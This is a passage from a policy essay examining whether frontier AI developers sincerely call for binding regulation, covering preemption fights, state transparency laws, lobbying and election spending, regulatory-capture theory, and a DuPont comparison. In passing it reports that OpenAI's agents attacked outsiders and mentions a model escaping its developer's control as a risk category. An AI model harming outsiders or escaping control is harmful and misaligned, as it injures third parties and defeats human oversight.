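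The 10-year ban failed that summer. A second attempt failed in December, when House Majority Leader Steve Scalise gave up trying to add preemption to the annual defense bill. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* reports that industry groups backed both efforts, neither of which offered a meaningful federal standard to replace the state laws. Trump endorsed preemption shortly after a White House visit by Nathan Leamer, whose organization gets money from OpenAI's Greg Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Build American AI, an affiliate of the political group Leading the Future, announced a $10 million advertising campaign for a single federal rule that would override state laws, according to *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025).

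Preemption does not have to weaken safety rules, because a strict federal law could bind all US developers equally, which no single state can guarantee. Transformer notes that almost everyone prefers federal rules to state ones. But the 2025 proposals would have removed the state laws without replacing them with strict federal rules. A developer that believed binding action was necessary therefore had good reason to oppose the proposals, as Anthropic did.

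### State transparency laws

Amodei writes that Anthropic supported and helped pass SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and SB 315 in Illinois. These transparency laws are meant to make developers disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. OpenAI was less supportive of SB 53. In August 2025 it asked Governor Newsom to treat developers as complying with state rules if they had already signed up to comparable federal or European ones.

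In November 2025, while the RAISE Act was waiting for the governor's signature, Brockman's political allies at Leading the Future began a multimillion-dollar campaign to keep the bill's lead sponsor, New York Assemblymember Alex Bores, out of Congress. Lau and colleagues report that the group called the bill part of a patchwork of state laws that would slow American progress and help China win the AI race. The bill at that stage would have banned developers from releasing "high-risk models".

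Anthropic's support for these laws is only modest evidence that it would accept restraint, because it already published much of what they require. Support for mandatory audits would be stronger evidence, since an outside auditor may find something the company would rather keep quiet. Axios reports that Bores accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory third-party audits in several states, including Massachusetts. Bores is not neutral, since OpenAI's president had helped fund the campaign against him. But his accusation is specific enough that OpenAI could answer it by publishing what it told legislators.

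### Beyond transparency

In June 2026 Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that disclosure had been the right goal while the risks were unclear, but that the government now needed to go further. He asked for mandatory testing by outsiders and for government power to block unsafe models, comparing this to how the Federal Aviation Administration regulates airplanes. Anthropic published a legislative proposal with the essay and promised to back it with substantial funding. The proposal would apply only to the largest developers, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Axios reports that Anthropic also became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development. However, Amodei considers a pause undesirable at present.

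The employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, had more than 1,100 signatures when it appeared in July and later reached 1,386. The signatories worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and wrote that "intense competitive pressure" prevented any company from slowing down alone. They asked Washington to back an international framework but did not specify a law. According to Axios, Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed with White House officials the "need" to slow development.

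OpenAI went further on September 9, when it called for mandatory national safety rules, Reuters reported. Three days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called on governments to make every frontier developer admit embedded evaluators. He also wanted developers in democratic countries to agree on limits to the rate of AI progress, which he said would require government support. Altman replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. Hassabis and Musk also backed the direction of the proposal. But Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, and cited Meta's own decision to delay a model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat.

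On September 16, TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* pointed out that nobody involved had said which upcoming model would be delayed as a result. That criticism no longer applied to OpenAI after it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra less than two weeks later, or to Anthropic after it announced its training delay in November. But agreeing that AI should slow down is different from asking for a law, and most of the executives who endorsed pacing in September did not say which rules Congress should pass.

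### The statements of November 30

Amodei's second essay makes the clearest request from any of these companies. He wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law" (quoted in VandeHei and Allen, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, 2026). According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), he asked Congress to let officials block the training as well as the release of unsafe models, and proposed a waiting period of about 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model could help improve its successor.

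He also wanted the federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, he adds that a company that complies with the law should still be liable for harm it causes by failing to take reasonable care. These positions fit Anthropic's opposition to preemption in 2025. But Amodei calls his proposal an early outline, so legislators would still have to turn it into a bill.

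In its post of the same day, OpenAI writes that developers should work together to establish "common standards" and should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. The post does not say who would enforce this, and it does not mention Congress, legislation or a regulator. Altman was just as general in his accompanying post on X, calling the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*.

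VandeHei and Allen describe OpenAI and Anthropic as "begging" for limits, which blurs the difference between standards that companies write for themselves and binding government action. OpenAI did call for binding action in September, when it asked for mandatory rules, and it has not withdrawn that request. But it was more specific about public enforcement in 2023, when it described an authority with powers to inspect and restrict, than it was in November 2026.

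Leaders of other companies were vaguer. Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact based on the principle that humans must always control AI. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, said in an interview that week that "there is no path forward without regulation."

Anthropic and OpenAI both support three federal bills on exports. One would require closer tracking of Nvidia chips sold abroad, another would tighten limits on the chipmaking equipment China can buy, and the third would ban sales of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. Lawmakers were negotiating to include them in a defense bill that had to pass by the end of 2026, according to The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'*. The bills might help with pacing by keeping China further behind, but their direct costs fall on Nvidia, equipment makers and Chinese buyers, so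 supporting them does not show that a developer would accept limits on itself.

Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar have introduced a stricter bill that would outlaw superintelligence. Amodei rejects a halt, which puts him at odds with the bill. Common Dreams reports that Casar responded to Amodei's essay by posting, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better." Common Dreams also acknowledges that Amodei's plan has more detail and more explicit limits than the proposals from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI.

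### Lobbying disclosures

US law requires companies to disclose what they spend on lobbying the federal government. Anthropic spent $1.6 million in the first quarter of 2026 and OpenAI spent $1 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). In the second quarter they spent $1.97 million and $1.2 million, according to Quartz (2026). By then Anthropic had already exceeded its 2025 total of $3.1 million. In the third quarter they spent $2.11 million and $1.53 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Each company set a new record every quarter. Over the nine months, Anthropic spent about $5.6 million and OpenAI about $3.75 million.

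Larger technology companies spend more, but they also lobby on many issues besides AI. In the third quarter of 2025, Meta spent $5.8 million, Google $3.6 million and Microsoft $2 million, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). Six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, employed 307 lobbyists in early 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress. Alphabet, Google's parent, had 88 and Meta had 86, Fortune (2026) reported. Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million from all clients for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026).

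Anthropic spent more on lobbying than any other developer focused on AI while publicly asking for stricter rules. Fakti.bg's *AI firms spend record amounts on lobbying in US*, which summarizes a Financial Times report, describes the companies' aim as loosening regulation, which is too simple in Anthropic's case. Still, lobbying filings don't prove that Anthropic's lobbyists asked for the same rules in private. Companies must list the subjects they lobbied on, but Exame points out that a listed subject doesn't show whether a company supported or opposed a bill.

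In its third-quarter lobbying report, Anthropic listed AI provisions in a children's online safety bill, chip export controls, Trump's executive order renaming AI "superintelligence", and a bill to make data center companies bear electricity costs that households now pay. OpenAI listed cybersecurity tests for its most advanced models, frameworks for safety oversight, and antitrust protection for competitors that share information. Companies don't report their spending by subject, so outsiders can't tell whether either company worked as hard for safety rules as for its commercial interests.

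### Election spending

Companies and their executives spent far more on the 2026 midterm elections than Anthropic and OpenAI spent on lobbying. Most of the election money went through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on federal elections.

Leading the Future had $125 million from donors including Brockman and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. On the other side, Public First Action, which wants more government oversight of AI, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Both figures come from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*, which reviewed the groups' official disclosures.

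Brockman and his wife gave Leading the Future $25 million, and OpenAI's policy chief reportedly helped conceive the group, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both emphasize that the groups are independent of them. That claim matters more for OpenAI, because the donations came from Brockman, its president, and not the company. But Brockman also helps set OpenAI's public position. He wrote its November post with Altman, after paying for a campaign against the sponsor of a state safety law. Voters and legislators could reasonably treat both the post and the campaign as evidence of what OpenAI's leaders want.

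The candidates a super PAC supports show which laws it favors. Leading the Future planned to support candidates who favored one national approach to AI regulation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). It spent $8 million against Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act, while Public First spent $15 million for him. He lost his primary in June. Public First also supported Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, the architect of Colorado's AI law, and both won seats in the House. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* puts total spending at more than $63 million for Public First and at least $54 million for Leading the Future.

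By these totals, supporters of regulation outspent their main opponents. This contradicts Brendan Steinhauser, who leads an AI safety nonprofit and told reporters that all the money was on the side of no regulation, according to Infobae. Supporters of regulation still lost the most expensive contest between the two sides. Leading the Future won 41 of its 48 races, compared with 10 of 17 for supporters of regulation, but many of its candidates were in safe seats.

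The spending is also a poor substitute for a public call. Leading the Future's strategy was to avoid discussing AI in its advertisements. Public First's allies also ran some generic advertisements, including one that praised an Oregon congresswoman for standing up to drug companies. Such advertisements may win a politician's gratitude, but they give voters no evidence about the danger. A grateful politician may also still disagree with the donors on policy. Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he then came out in favor of state AI regulations that its donors opposed.

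After the Bores race, OpenAI's staff objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a second $25 million donation to Leading the Future. He and his wife still gave a total of $50 million during the election cycle, mostly to Republican campaigns, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler).

Meta focused on state politics. It announced $20 million for a committee in California and $45 million for another that works across the country, both supporting candidates friendly to the AI industry. Musk spent more than $445 million on the elections, but the money went to many causes, so the total is weak evidence of his position on AI safety.

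### The Trump administration's answer

The administration has mostly refused the companies' request for regulation. In September Vice President JD Vance said AI companies were "begging the government to regulate them", TechRadar reported. Later that month Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press. The White House Accord he signed that month is voluntary.

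David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's November proposal obvious "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that an industry or part of it shapes for its own benefit. He argued that large developers could absorb the costs but companies making small, specialized models could not, VandeHei and Allen report.

Trump has also asked Congress for a national AI law, but one that would override much of the states' regulation. According to Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms, Or What Divided Government Changes For Companies* (2026), his administration can keep pushing for this without Congress through an executive order and a Justice Department task force set up to challenge state AI laws.

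A refusal from the White House does not end developers' duty to call for intervention, because they can also ask Congress and the states. But for now it lets a company praise regulation at little risk, since the company can welcome strict rules while expecting the president to veto them. Its position on bills that could actually pass is therefore better evidence of sincerity.

### Prospects in Congress

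In the November 2026 elections, Democrats won majorities in both chambers of the Congress that meets in January 2027. With a few races undecided, they had 256 House seats to the Republicans' 169 and 55 Senate seats to the Republicans' 44, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026). Most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, so even a united Democratic party would need Republican votes. Trump can veto bills until January 2029, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators.

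National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* says preemption is now much less likely because Democrats generally want federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Commerce Committee, has proposed enforceable safety standards, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports. Representative Lori Trahan has drafted a bill making developers liable for some of the harm their AI causes. Bipartisan proposals include the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act. In an October poll, 66% of registered voters wanted more regulation of AI.

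National Law Review nevertheless predicts that Congress will hold hearings first and may not pass a comprehensive law before the 2028 elections, unless there is a major AI incident. Democrats disagree among themselves about licensing, liability and taxes. Opponents can also block a bill in either chamber, while its supporters have to win both and avoid a veto.

Developers' conduct matters more when a few Republican senators could decide whether a bill passes, because those senators might take a warning more seriously from the companies that build AI than from Democrats. One developer lobbying quietly against a bill could cancel the effect of another's public support. The new Congress can also call executives to testify and ask which bills they support. For example, it could ask Amodei, who thinks developers should pay for harm they cause through carelessness, whether he supports Trahan's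 draft, and ask OpenAI, which has requested mandatory national rules, whether it supports Cantwell's framework.

### How far each company meets the duty

Anthropic comes closest to doing everything the duty to call could require, from not opposing sound rules to spending money on a specific law. It has donated about $40 million to Public First Action, which is seven times what it spent on federal lobbying in the first nine months of 2026 but only about 0.05% of what it raised from its stock-market listing. Its weakest point is that it has not said clearly when it would stop. OpenAI has disclosed serious incidents and asked for mandatory rules, but it has not publicly supported a particular safety bill.

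Lobbying figures in the table cover every subject a company lobbied on, and the periods differ.

| Company | Strongest public call | Specific bills supported | Bills opposed | Money spent | How far it meets the duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Federal law with power to block training (November 2026) | SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315; three export-control bills | Ten-year ban on state AI laws (2025) | $5.6 million on lobbying, January to September 2026; about $40 million to Public First Action | Does most of what the duty could require; its condition for stopping is vague |
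| OpenAI | Mandatory national safety rules (September 2026) | Three export-control bills | SB 1047; state audit proposals, according to Bores | $3.75 million on lobbying, January to September 2026; separately, $25 million from Brockman and his wife to Leading the Future | Discloses some dangers and calls for rules in general; mixed record on actual bills |
| Google | Global pact on human control of AI (Hassabis, November 2026) | None named in that call | SB 1047 | $3.6 million on lobbying, third quarter of 2025 | Makes a general call, not one for a specific law |
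| Microsoft | "No path forward without regulation" (Suleyman, late 2026) | None named in that call | — | $2 million on lobbying, third quarter of 2025 | Makes a general call, not one for a specific law |
| Meta | None comparable; Zuckerberg doubted the need for a joint slowdown (September 2026) | — | SB 1047 | $5.8 million on lobbying, third quarter of 2025; $65 million announced for state elections | Has said when it would stop, but falls short on calling for a law |
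| xAI | Musk's support for the direction of Amodei's plan (September 2026) | SB 1047 (Musk) | — | More than $445 million from Musk on the midterms, for many causes | Its owner backed one specific bill in 2024 and has made only a general call since |

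## Whether the calls serve those who make them

After Amodei called for pacing in September, President Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them, according to a column in The New Indian Express. Economists have long argued, in the theory of regulatory capture, that companies often ask for regulation because they expect to profit from it.

### How a company can profit from regulation

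George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries generally acquire regulation and use it for their own benefit. Governments can give companies things they can't get for themselves, such as subsidies, fixed prices and barriers to new competitors. A few companies share the gains, while the cost is spread across many customers. If a rule costs 50 million customers $4 a year each and four companies share the $200 million, each company can afford to spend millions lobbying for the rule, but few customers would give up an afternoon to save $4. Stigler's examples included the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated US airlines and, as Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) points out, never approved a new major carrier in 40 years.

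In *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained how a company can gain from a rule that costs it money. If the rule costs its rivals more, they have to raise their prices or leave the market.

Suppose a law makes every AI developer pay $20 million a year for audits. That is 0.2% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion a year. A company with $30 million in revenue and $5 million in profit would lose $15 million a year, so it closes. If ten such companies close, customers who spent $300 million a year with them need another supplier. If the large company keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar of sales as profit, it recovers its $20 million by winning a third of that business and comes out $10 million ahead if it wins half.

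A charge of 0.2% of revenue would cost the large company the same $20 million, but each small one only $60,000. The small companies would survive, so the large one would gain nothing from the charge. A large company looking for an advantage should therefore prefer fixed costs to costs that grow with revenue.

Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) helps explain why rules that serve private interests can win public support. Laws against selling alcohol on Sundays pleased Baptists, who objected to drinking, and bootleggers, who had no legal competition while the shops were closed. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the laws, and the bootleggers had a financial reason to support the same politicians. The two groups didn't have to cooperate. Both motives can exist within one company, where a safety researcher may want audits because she fears a catastrophe and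 an investor may want them because they keep out competitors.

### The charge in 2026

In October 2025, David Sacks accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). In August 2026, he called a proposed body to test and approve models a "DMV for AI", after the US offices where drivers wait in line for licenses. He predicted that approvals would take years and China would win.

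His complaint about fixed costs concerns the number of models a company makes as well as its size. According to VandeHei and Allen, he thinks the costs are easiest to absorb for a developer whose "product is a single model family". Suppose an assessment costs $1 million per model. A developer that sells one model to millions of people would hardly notice the expense, but a company that builds 50 custom models for business clients, at $500,000 each, would owe $50 million on revenue of $25 million.

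In September, Sacks had told Amodei and Altman that they needed no one's permission to slow down. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces his post, in which he argues that the two companies have a duopoly at the frontier and that lawsuits and customers already punish unsafe products. But he also urges them to agree not to build superintelligence, while accusing them of wanting to form a cartel. An agreement between competitors is what creates the antitrust problem. Customers also don't punish every kind of harm. Aditya Sinha, a columnist for The New Indian Express, notes that OpenAI's agents attacked outsiders, whose losses customers would not consider when choosing a product.

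Karpf thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but his proposals all benefit Anthropic, because they would make rivals adopt practices it already follows. He is particularly skeptical of embedded evaluators. Bank supervisors, whom Amodei cites as a precedent, work inside banks because the government requires it. Karpf compares evaluators without government backing to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse. He expects evaluators to apply for jobs at the company they are supposed to check if they earn a fifth of what the staff around them do.

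Sacks and Karpf both suspect that AI developers' calls for regulation serve the developers themselves. Sacks wants less regulation, whereas Karpf wants government to write and enforce the rules without letting the industry design them. Karpf's criticism is therefore compatible with a duty to call for government intervention.

Founders of smaller companies have made a similar complaint. In 2024 the startup incubator Y Combinator and more than 100 founders signed a letter opposing SB 1047. They feared that the bill's liability rules would discourage small and open-source developers, although it covered only models that cost over $100 million to train. Investors and larger companies now make this case too. Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded the software company Palantir and has invested in Anthropic, warned in September 2026 that fear-driven regulation could create an oligopoly, according to Open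 Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026). His warning is more persuasive because an oligopoly might benefit his stake in Anthropic. Sinha reports that the heads of Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI, who had commercial interests of their own, phoned Trump in August to stop a proposed industry regulator, arguing that it would entrench the three leading developers.

### Exempting smaller companies

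The simplest reply to Sacks is to exempt companies that can't afford to comply. According to Frazier's *How to Handle "The Adolescence of Technology" Like Adults* (2026), SB 53 and the RAISE Act reserve their main duties for developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. This removes most of the direct advantage in the audit example. But Frazier notes that startups dispute that such exemptions free them from higher costs. One possible reason is that large customers may demand the same paperwork from every supplier, even those the law exempts.

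An exemption based on computing power can also become outdated. In October, Sacks attacked Anthropic's draft federal bill, which classified models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier systems, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He argued that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about twice that many operations to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023, so the threshold no longer distinguishes frontier models from others. If computing costs fell 30% a year, a training run that costs $20 million today would cost under $2.5 million in six years. Legislators could fix this by raising the threshold over time or adding a revenue test.

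Well-written exemptions for small companies therefore answer the charge that fixed costs favor large ones, but they leave a gap in safety, because a small company might release a dangerous model that anyone could download and modify. The more a law protects small companies from its costs, the more it relies on their models being less dangerous.

### Rules that bind the proposer

Anthropic can also reply that its proposals would burden it more than anyone else. But Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help improve its successor could delay a rival just as long, even though the leading developer would face it first. If the leader finishes such a model in January, its rival finishes an equally capable one in April, and each has to wait 90 days, the leader can use its model from April and the rival from July, so the leader keeps its three-month lead. Sinha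 argues more broadly that certification at each level of capability would freeze the companies' ranking.

If the wait applied only to models that advanced the frontier, the leader would still have to wait until April, but the rival would be exempt because its model would no longer be an advance when it arrived. Both could start in April, and the lead would disappear. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait applies to models that advance the frontier, so a law modeled on it would restrict the leader most. Whether this reply works depends on how the law defines the models that must wait, and few voters will read that definition.

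The capture theory also has trouble explaining how the government has treated Anthropic. The Trump administration banned the company from the Pentagon early in 2026, and in June forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Sinha observes that a company doesn't usually capture a regulator that is punishing it. Still, such treatment could give a company a different selfish reason to want a law, since even strict rules may be better for business than unpredictable ones. Constantin (2026), in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation*, describes AI executives who had backed Trump's deregulation complaining that his improvised crackdown was worse than anything President Biden had proposed.

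### Preemption and liability

A company seeking protection would want a federal law that overrode tougher state laws and shielded it from lawsuits if it complied. In his November essay, Amodei rejected such a shield and, for the most part, overriding state laws. His position also answers Townhall's complaint that his September essay left out product liability. Liability grows with the harm a product does, so it could cost Anthropic more than an audit with a fixed price.

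Anthropic's own draft bill, which the company had been circulating confidentially in Congress before Politico published it in October, was less reassuring. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that it would have overridden some state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) points out that this would exclude AI-powered fraud.

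Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable", but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that two House members introduced in July. The draft would have let evaluators register without a license, and Bullock expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding checks. After several days of criticism, Anthropic said its wording on preemption was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. By the end of November, Amodei was asking for tests by government agencies or licensed third parties, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a report in Greek.

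The October draft is evidence of a danger that Sacks's argument leaves out. A company can benefit from a law too weak to restrain it, as well as from one too expensive for its rivals. Anthropic's opposition to preemption and liability shields is a good reply as a statement of principle, but the draft is a reason to judge the company by the bills it gives legislators.

### Whether the warnings are marketing

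Some critics say the warnings are advertising, whether or not the law changes. A company that says its product might overpower humanity also implies that the product is extremely capable. In May 2025 Sacks accused Amodei of choosing "the most sensationalist version of what could be a legitimate concern". He accepted that superintelligence might escape human control, but said there was no evidence to justify so much alarm.

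Game theorists call a message cheap talk if sending it does not itself leave the sender worse off. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that such messages carry less information as the interests of the sender and the listener diverge. If a warning brings a company publicity and does it no harm, the company will issue it whether or not it is worried. Sinha remarks that when three chief executives endorsed pacing in September, none named a rate. One of the three was Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI had helped stop the proposed regulator a month earlier.

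A costly signal is more informative. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence argued that employers can infer a job applicant's ability from their education, even if it taught them nothing useful, as long as less able people find it harder to obtain. Suppose that delaying a model costs a developer $100 million. A worried company would pay $120 million for the extra safety and an indifferent one would pay $10 million. Only the worried company would delay, so a delay shows that a company is worried. If a delay also earned $95 million in goodwill from customers and investors, the indifferent company would gain $105 million from it and would delay too. A delay is therefore informative only if its cost, minus the goodwill it earns, is more than an indifferent company would pay for the extra safety.

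Mowshowitz finds that risk reports from Anthropic and OpenAI often contain facts that are embarrassing to the company, alarming, or both. Such facts make poor advertising, as does Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

### Tests of sincerity

Outsiders can test a company's sincerity indirectly, by checking whether it accepts burdens that an insincere company would avoid. The table applies four such tests to Anthropic, the company critics most often accuse of regulatory capture.

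| Test | Evidence for sincerity | Weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting rules that would cost the company its lead | Proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps build its successor | The leader keeps its lead if rivals wait equally long |
| Accepting outside inspection | Gives METR broad access to its staff and systems | Anthropic chose METR and can withdraw the access |
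| Backing a specific bill | Endorsed SB 53 | Already did much of what the law requires |
| Spending against its own commercial interest | Funds a political group that wants more oversight of AI | Oversight could also help Anthropic against rivals |

Inspection is a stronger test when the inspector has no ties to the company. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an opinion piece, alleges that METR receives funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. It also notes that METR says it takes no money from AI companies. Such ties don't show that METR has softened a finding.

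A company that endorses someone else's bill gives better evidence that its calls are not self-serving than one that promotes its own, because it has less control over the terms. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said it would have preferred a federal law but that AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". OpenAI also has some evidence in its favor. According to Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About*, which is hostile to the companies' campaign, OpenAI's September essay calling for national safety rules endorsed four pending California bills.

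Lobbying totals are hard to interpret because they combine spending to influence safety rules with spending to win commercial favors. Mother Jones reports, for example, that Anthropic spent at least $90,000 in a year lobbying California for policies that help data centers.

In Yandle's story, bootleggers and Baptists both support closing the shops on Sundays, but bootleggers oppose police raids on bootleggers, while Baptists support them. Legislators could similarly get a better test of a developer's motives by offering it a second rule that would be just as safe but give it less advantage. In the audit example, the 11 companies owe $220 million in total. If they split that by revenue instead of equally, each small company would owe about $640,000 and survive, and the large one would owe about $214 million. The large company could fairly object to paying for audits of models that pose little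 danger. But if it rejected every version that spared its rivals, legislators would have good reason to doubt that safety was its main concern.

### DuPont and the ozone layer

DuPont was the world's largest maker of CFCs, chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if credible evidence showed a health hazard, but spent years opposing regulation. In 1986 it supported an international limit, and the next year governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to cut CFC production. In early March 1988 DuPont's chairman told three senators that the evidence did not justify drastic cuts. Less than three weeks later, after a NASA-led panel reported new evidence of ozone loss, the company announced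 that it would phase out CFCs entirely.

DuPont had commercial reasons to change its mind. CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue, and the substitutes were too expensive to sell while CFCs remained legal. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in a 1997 paper that regulation served DuPont's business strategy by creating a market for those substitutes. The new scientific evidence also mattered, and DuPont had reason to take it seriously because it feared lawsuits and bad publicity. The timing of DuPont's change fits both the commercial and the scientific explanations.

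The public benefited. A UN-backed assessment in 2023 projected that the ozone layer would recover to its 1980 level over most of the world by about 2040. But some of the replacements, called HFCs, turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to phase those down too. DuPont's interest in selling substitutes helped protect the ozone layer, but it gave the company little reason to look for harm the substitutes might do.

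The comparison with AI is imperfect. Governments could rely on atmospheric measurements that DuPont did not control, whereas AI developers hold most of the evidence about their unreleased models. DuPont could also sell a substitute for the product it gave up. A developer that slows down can keep selling its existing models, but it has no obvious substitute for the next one.

Meat inspection had a more mixed result, since it may have both made meat safer and helped the largest companies. Malone News, relying on work by the economist Patrick Newman, recounts that large US meatpackers had supported federal inspection since 1891 because it reopened European markets to them. When Congress expanded inspection in 1906, after Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* exposed the industry's conditions, these meatpackers mainly fought over who would pay. They got taxpayers to keep paying the inspectors,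 while smaller companies had to meet the new requirements.

### Separating motive from merit

These cases suggest that a selfish motive, like hypocrisy, is a reason to read a bill closely but not to reject it. A sincere supporter can also propose a law that unintentionally protects incumbents.

A self-interested call can also fulfill the duty. Immanuel Kant described a shopkeeper who charges every customer the same fair price because honesty is good for business. Kant thought the shopkeeper did what duty requires but deserved no moral credit, since he did not act from duty. Similarly, a developer fulfills the duty to call if it sincerely wants a sound law to pass and be effective, and works toward that, even if it also expects to profit. A company that asks for a law while counting on Congress to reject it does not fulfill the duty, even if its other motives are noble.

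A company's motive still helps predict what it will do next. Kant's shopkeeper, who is honest because it is good for business, may start cheating when that becomes more profitable. Similarly, a developer that supports limits on the pace of AI development while it leads may oppose them when it falls behind. Legislators should therefore want commitments that will last even if the company's interests change.

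### Asking without drafting

A developer can't deal with its conflict of interest by staying silent, the way a judge can step aside for another judge, because no one else can replace its testimony about its own unreleased models. Like a witness with a stake in the case, it should testify and disclose that stake, but it shouldn't decide the outcome.

The conflict of interest therefore affects how a developer should ask for intervention. The developer can publish its evidence, say what a law should achieve, and leave the wording to legislators and advisers with no stake in the industry. Noah (2026) similarly argues in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* that regulation is necessary but that Anthropic and OpenAI should not supply the solution.

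This seems to conflict with the requirement to ask for a specific law, but a developer can usually do that without writing one. It can endorse someone else's bill and list the changes it wants, as Anthropic could have done with the FRONTIER Act in October. When no suitable bill exists, a company's draft may be better than nothing, since its engineers may be the only people who know whether a proposed test would work. The company should publish the draft immediately so that rivals and critics can look for clauses that favor it. Anthropic published its general framework in June, but the public saw the text of its bill only because of a leak.

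The same reasoning applies to enforcement. A developer can explain what evaluators need to see without choosing or paying them, and it can supply data on computing costs without setting the threshold that determines which of its rivals the law covers.

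## What a law would have to do, and whether one country can do it

A developer that asks for binding government action assumes that government can slow or end the race. A law could do this by making racing unprofitable or by giving officials the power to stop it. But if only one country passes such a law, developers elsewhere may take the lead.

### How large a penalty has to be

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 8, 5, 1 and −2, a developer gains 3 by racing, whatever its rival does. A penalty above 3 therefore makes holding back the dominant strategy if regulators catch every violation. The table also shows the case where they catch only half.

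| A developer's choice | Payoff if the rival holds back | Payoff if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 5 | −2 |
| Race, with no penalty | 8 | 1 |
| Race, with a penalty of 4 and certain detection | 4 | −3 |
| Race, with a penalty of 4 and a 50% chance of detection | 6 | −1 |
| Race, with a penalty of 7 and a 50% chance of detection | 4.5 | −2.5 |

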